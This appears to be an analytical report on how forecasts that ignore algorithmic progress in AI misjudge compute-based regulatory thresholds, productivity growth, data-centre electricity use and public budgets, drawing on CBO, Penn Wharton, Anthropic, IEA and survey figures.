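A threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute used to run a model. On tests where reasoning helps about as much as ten times the pretraining compute would, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an ordinary one trained with 2 × 10^25, but only the second would exceed the EU threshold.

Better methods can also improve a model after its developer has finished training it. Heim and Koessler cite post-training gains equivalent to a 5× to 20× increase in training compute, and suggest that regulators leave a margin of about tenfold for future techniques. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of pretraining compute when Heim and Koessler wrote, so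 a company could improve a model greatly without passing that limit.

The compute a model needs during use partly limits the danger it poses. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time, its user may need a large cluster, which governments could already be monitoring. But a model that takes 10,000 chips to train can run on a few, and algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed to run models.

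A regulator who wants a compute threshold to track a capability should not adjust it by a rate that covers only pretraining, such as the 3× from the 2024 study of language models. Even if that rate were exactly right, the threshold would not account for gains from later training and longer use.

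## What the assumption does to growth and electricity forecasts

Leaving out algorithmic progress weakens a compute threshold meant to mark a capability, but in economic forecasts the direction of the error depends on what is being forecast. A forecaster who holds AI's abilities fixed will tend to underestimate productivity growth, because better models can take on more tasks. A forecaster who holds AI's efficiency fixed will overestimate the electricity each task uses. Total electricity use is harder to predict, since people use more AI when it gets cheaper.

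### Growth forecasts that hold AI still

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. With that gain included, CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. CBO ties the gain to wider adoption, but firms could be adopting today's models or much better ones, so that explanation doesn't show how much CBO assumes AI will improve.

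The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that estimates the effects of fiscal policy, combines Acemoglu's task formula with an adoption path taken from earlier technologies. Its *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that generative AI will make TFP and GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. This adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in the first decade, 0.07 points over the next two decades and 0.03 points after that.

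AI's boost to growth should fade if its abilities stay close to those already measured while adoption rises. Once every firm that can profit from the tools has them, the extra growth stops, though the economy stays larger than it would have been without AI. If algorithms kept improving, firms would keep finding new tasks for AI and the boost would last longer. Penn Wharton Budget Model warns that its data cover only AI's early effects and that new developments could change the estimates significantly.

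Anthropic's November 2025 estimate of an extra 1.8 percent a year in labour productivity explicitly assumes that Claude's abilities and people's skill in using them stay fixed. It also assigns no gain to tasks that did not appear in its sample of conversations, which lowers the figure further.

Compounding the published yearly rates puts these forecasts on one scale:

| Forecast | Treatment of AI's abilities | TFP gain after about ten years |
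|---|---|---|
| CBO | Not separated from wider use | About 1% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Early measured effects, spreading gradually | 1.5% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Fixed at the models of late 2025 | About 11% |
| The same, after a revision in January 2026 | Fixed, with failed tasks counted | About 6% |

The highest figure is about 11 times the lowest. None of these forecasts includes a stated rate of algorithmic progress, so most of the spread must come from other assumptions, such as how much time AI saves on a task and how many firms use it.

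The January revision illustrates how a fixed input gets into a forecast. Anthropic (2026) studied work that people gave Claude in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports the success rates. When companies used Claude through their own software, it completed about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45 percent of those over five hours. The success rate fell to 50 percent for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In the chat application, where users can correct Claude as it works, it fell to 50 percent at an estimated 19 hours.

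Counting failures is right for a measurement of 2025, but using the revised figure as a ten-year forecast assumes that Claude will still fail at the same tasks in 2035. If the 3.5-hour point rose as fast as METR's time horizon did, doubling every seven months, it would reach about 38 hours in two years. The comparison is only rough, because METR uses set test tasks and Anthropic uses its customers' work.

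### Asking economists for growth under each scenario

A survey published in 2026 avoids choosing one rate of progress. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes how economists gave probabilities to different levels of AI progress by 2030. They put 47 percent on a moderate scenario, in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, and 14 percent on a rapid one. If slow progress is the only other scenario, it gets the remaining 39 percent. The respondents also forecast economic growth for each scenario. The medians below come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*:

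| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' probability | Median forecast of yearly GDP growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% |

Weighting the medians by the probabilities gives average growth of about 2.6 percent. A forecast that assumed only slow progress would be 0.6 percentage points below the economists' average, even though slow progress is plausible. AI experts expected higher growth in the rapid scenario, at 5.3 percent by 2050.

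But disagreement about AI explained little of the disagreement about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the survey team as finding that only 5.2 percent of the variance came from differences between the scenarios. The rest came from people who expected different growth under the same scenario. Some presumably think that firms will reorganise quickly, and others that a few hard tasks will hold back growth.

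This is the best evidence against treating algorithmic progress as the main uncertainty in a growth forecast. But the share depends partly on how unlikely the respondents thought rapid progress was, and Todd's review found that forecasters have often underestimated AI. If the respondents had given the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance, differences between scenarios would probably have accounted for a larger share.

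### Cheaper tasks and total electricity

Electricity forecasters start from a measured total. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity. It also finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

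A forecast that holds energy use per prompt fixed can be badly wrong. Google reported that its median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, after a 33-fold reduction over the 12 months to May 2025 (IEA (2026), *Key Questions on Energy and AI*). The figure a year earlier would have been about 8 watt-hours. Ten billion prompts a day, roughly the number of internet searches, would use 29 TWh a year at the old rate and 0.9 TWh at the new one.

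Algorithms account for only part of this tenfold gain. The IEA cites Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for training roughly 3× a year, and finds that leading chips do 30 to 40 percent more computation per watt each year. Together these give only about 4× a year. Smaller models and better scheduling of work on the chips probably supply much of the rest. Because the 3× estimate is for training, it is only an indirect guide to the electricity a model uses to answer questions.

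Total electricity is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose energy per task falls fivefold:

| Growth in use | Total electricity, compared with today | Forecast with energy per task frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 60% | 300% |
| 5× | 100% | 500% |
| 8× | 160% | 800% |

The frozen forecast is five times too high if the forecaster gets the growth in use right. That is a big condition, because some of the growth happens only if tasks become cheaper. A forecaster who expected use to grow 1.5-fold at today's cost would predict a total of 150 percent of today's. If lower costs then led to eightfold use, the true total would be 160 percent, and the frozen forecast would be slightly too low.

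Economists call the increase in demand when use gets cheaper a rebound, and they call it the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total energy use. If the price of a task falls as fast as its energy use, total energy use stays the same at an elasticity of 1, meaning that each 1 percent fall in price brings 1 percent more use. The three rows correspond to elasticities of about 0.7, 1 and 1.3 if lower prices cause all the growth in use. But people would use more AI anyway as it improved, so the observed growth overstates the response to price.

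New kinds of task also make electricity use harder to forecast. The IEA roughly estimates that a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of chip electricity to write a short text, but about 50 watt-hours when it works as an agent, planning and carrying out several steps with long reasoning in between. If 1 percent of text requests became such agent tasks, electricity use would rise to 11 times today's level with no change in the number of requests. After a fivefold improvement in efficiency, it would still be 2.2 times today's level.

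Recent data suggest that the amount of AI work is growing faster than its efficiency. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. If all their work had become ten times as efficient, they would have had to do 15 times as much of it to use that much electricity. Major model providers reported only a threefold increase in active users. Heavier tasks and the training of new models probably explain much of the difference, though companies don't publish a breakdown.

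### What the IEA's scenarios hold fixed

The IEA has four cases for data centres, and the Base Case is its central projection. Lift-Off has faster adoption of AI and fewer bottlenecks in supplying chips and power, and Headwinds has slower adoption and less investment. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI follows the Base Case, but companies choose smaller models for simple jobs, keep improving efficiency and perhaps run more AI on users' own devices.

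The High Efficiency Case keeps demand the same to isolate the direct saving from better models and chips, much as a frozen baseline isolates the effect of new technology. This leaves out the rebound in use, though the IEA says in the same report that efficiency gains are encouraging wider adoption. Anyone who reads the case as a forecast would therefore probably underestimate electricity use.

The IEA's Base Case projection of data centre electricity use has hardly changed in a year of very fast AI progress. In 2025, the agency's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh for 2030, and the April 2026 figure is 950 TWh. *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf's June 2026 presentation for the agency, attributed the stability to bottlenecks in energy and equipment supply. The method also contributes, because the IEA counts the servers that manufacturers expect to ship and estimates how much power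 they will draw. In the Base Case, shipments of AI chips rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and AI-focused data centres reach about 465 TWh.

Under this method, better algorithms change the total only if they change how many servers companies buy or how hard they run them. For the next few years, supply may limit purchases. Analysts cited by the IEA think factories can make enough fast memory for about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, close to the amount assumed in the Base Case. While that limit holds, companies are likely to use efficiency gains to get more work out of the same machines. After 2030 the limit should loosen, and the IEA thinks demand could exceed its projection.

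Past forecasters of data-centre electricity use faced a similar problem. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005 and again between 2017 and 2022. Each time, growth then slowed because companies trying to cut costs made their software and hardware more efficient. A forecaster in 2005 who extended the trend of the previous five years would have predicted that use would double by 2010 and again by 2015, which would have been too high.

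Applications for grid connections can mislead in the same direction. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of the proposed projects will never go ahead, but planners can't wait to find out which, because a grid connection can take five to ten years and a new gas turbine about five. If they build for every application, other customers may have to pay for unused plants. They will build too little, though, if they count on large efficiency savings that end up going into extra use. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer data centres faster connections in return for cutting their use when power is short, which helps however fast algorithms improve.

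The growth forecast also affects the electricity forecast. Working with the OECD, the IEA estimated task by task how much AI could raise productivity, and found that the extra output would make world energy demand 1 to 4 percent higher in 2035. Known uses of AI could save energy equal to 3 percent of final consumption by the same year, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. The net effect could therefore be to raise or lower energy demand. Energy policy and energy technology matter more than either the extra output or the savings.

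### Budgets that count on growth

The case for assuming little progress is strongest in public budgets, because a government can spend the proceeds of growth before the growth happens. American federal debt is already about 100 percent of GDP. *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, reports that CBO expects debt to reach 120 percent of GDP by 2036, with deficits totaling $24.4 trillion over the decade. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, models four AI scenarios and finds that the growth rate affects deficits far more than any other variable.

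Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as America's, and the government collects 18 percent of output in taxes. The government plans for annual growth of 3.0 percent, the White House's figure, but growth turns out to be 1.8 percent, CBO's figure. Over ten years, the government collects about $4.1 trillion less than planned, including $0.8 trillion in the tenth year alone, when the economy is 11 percent smaller than the plan assumed. It must borrow the difference and pay interest on it. If growth fell short only by the 0.1 percentage point that CBO attributes to AI, the lost revenue would be about $330 billion over the ten years.

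The White House's optimistic figure rests partly on AI. The reporters Lawder and Cowan wrote that Trump administration officials were projecting growth of 3 to 4 percent for 2026, citing investment in factories and AI data centres, while CBO expected only a nominal boost from AI productivity. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's very preliminary estimate is that AI could cut deficits by $400 billion over ten years, which is less than 2 percent of the deficits CBO projects.

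According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), researchers at Yale modelled a larger gain, with productivity growing 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. They found that the deficit would shrink. After five years, the economy would produce about 3.5 percent more than on the old trend. The scenario assumes that people who lose work to AI gradually find other jobs.

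That assumption matters as much as the growth rate. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected only 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, which Marginal Revolution equates to about 10 million fewer jobs. Social Security depends heavily on wage taxes, and its retirement fund is already due to run out of reserves in 2032, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Faster growth with fewer wage earners could leave the fund worse off than a modest boom with full employment. The Brookings paper adds that AI could raise interest rates and help people live longer, both of which would cost the government money.

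A budget office can publish a central case with separate cases for slower and faster AI, as the Brookings and Yale researchers did, rather than put all this into one number. The IEA already does something similar with policy. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief, one of the agency's main scenarios counts only policies already in law or in force, and another adds firm plans that have not taken effect yet. A budget office could likewise publish one forecast with only the AI that exists today and another in which AI keeps improving.

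Publishing extra cases doesn't settle which one determines spending. A government could still choose the optimistic one as its baseline, but outsiders could see how much of its promised deficit reduction depends on AI that nobody has built. A budget office could also get the central case wrong by treating today's AI as the most likely future. The economists in the survey thought moderate progress more likely than slow progress, so a central case with no improvement would be below their expectations.

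Governments can also base their permanent spending on the central case and wait for higher tax receipts before spending more. Waiting for evidence works better for a budget than for a dangerous AI capability. The treasury can count its receipts every month, and if it waits a year to be sure that growth has risen, it delays the extra spending but still has the money.
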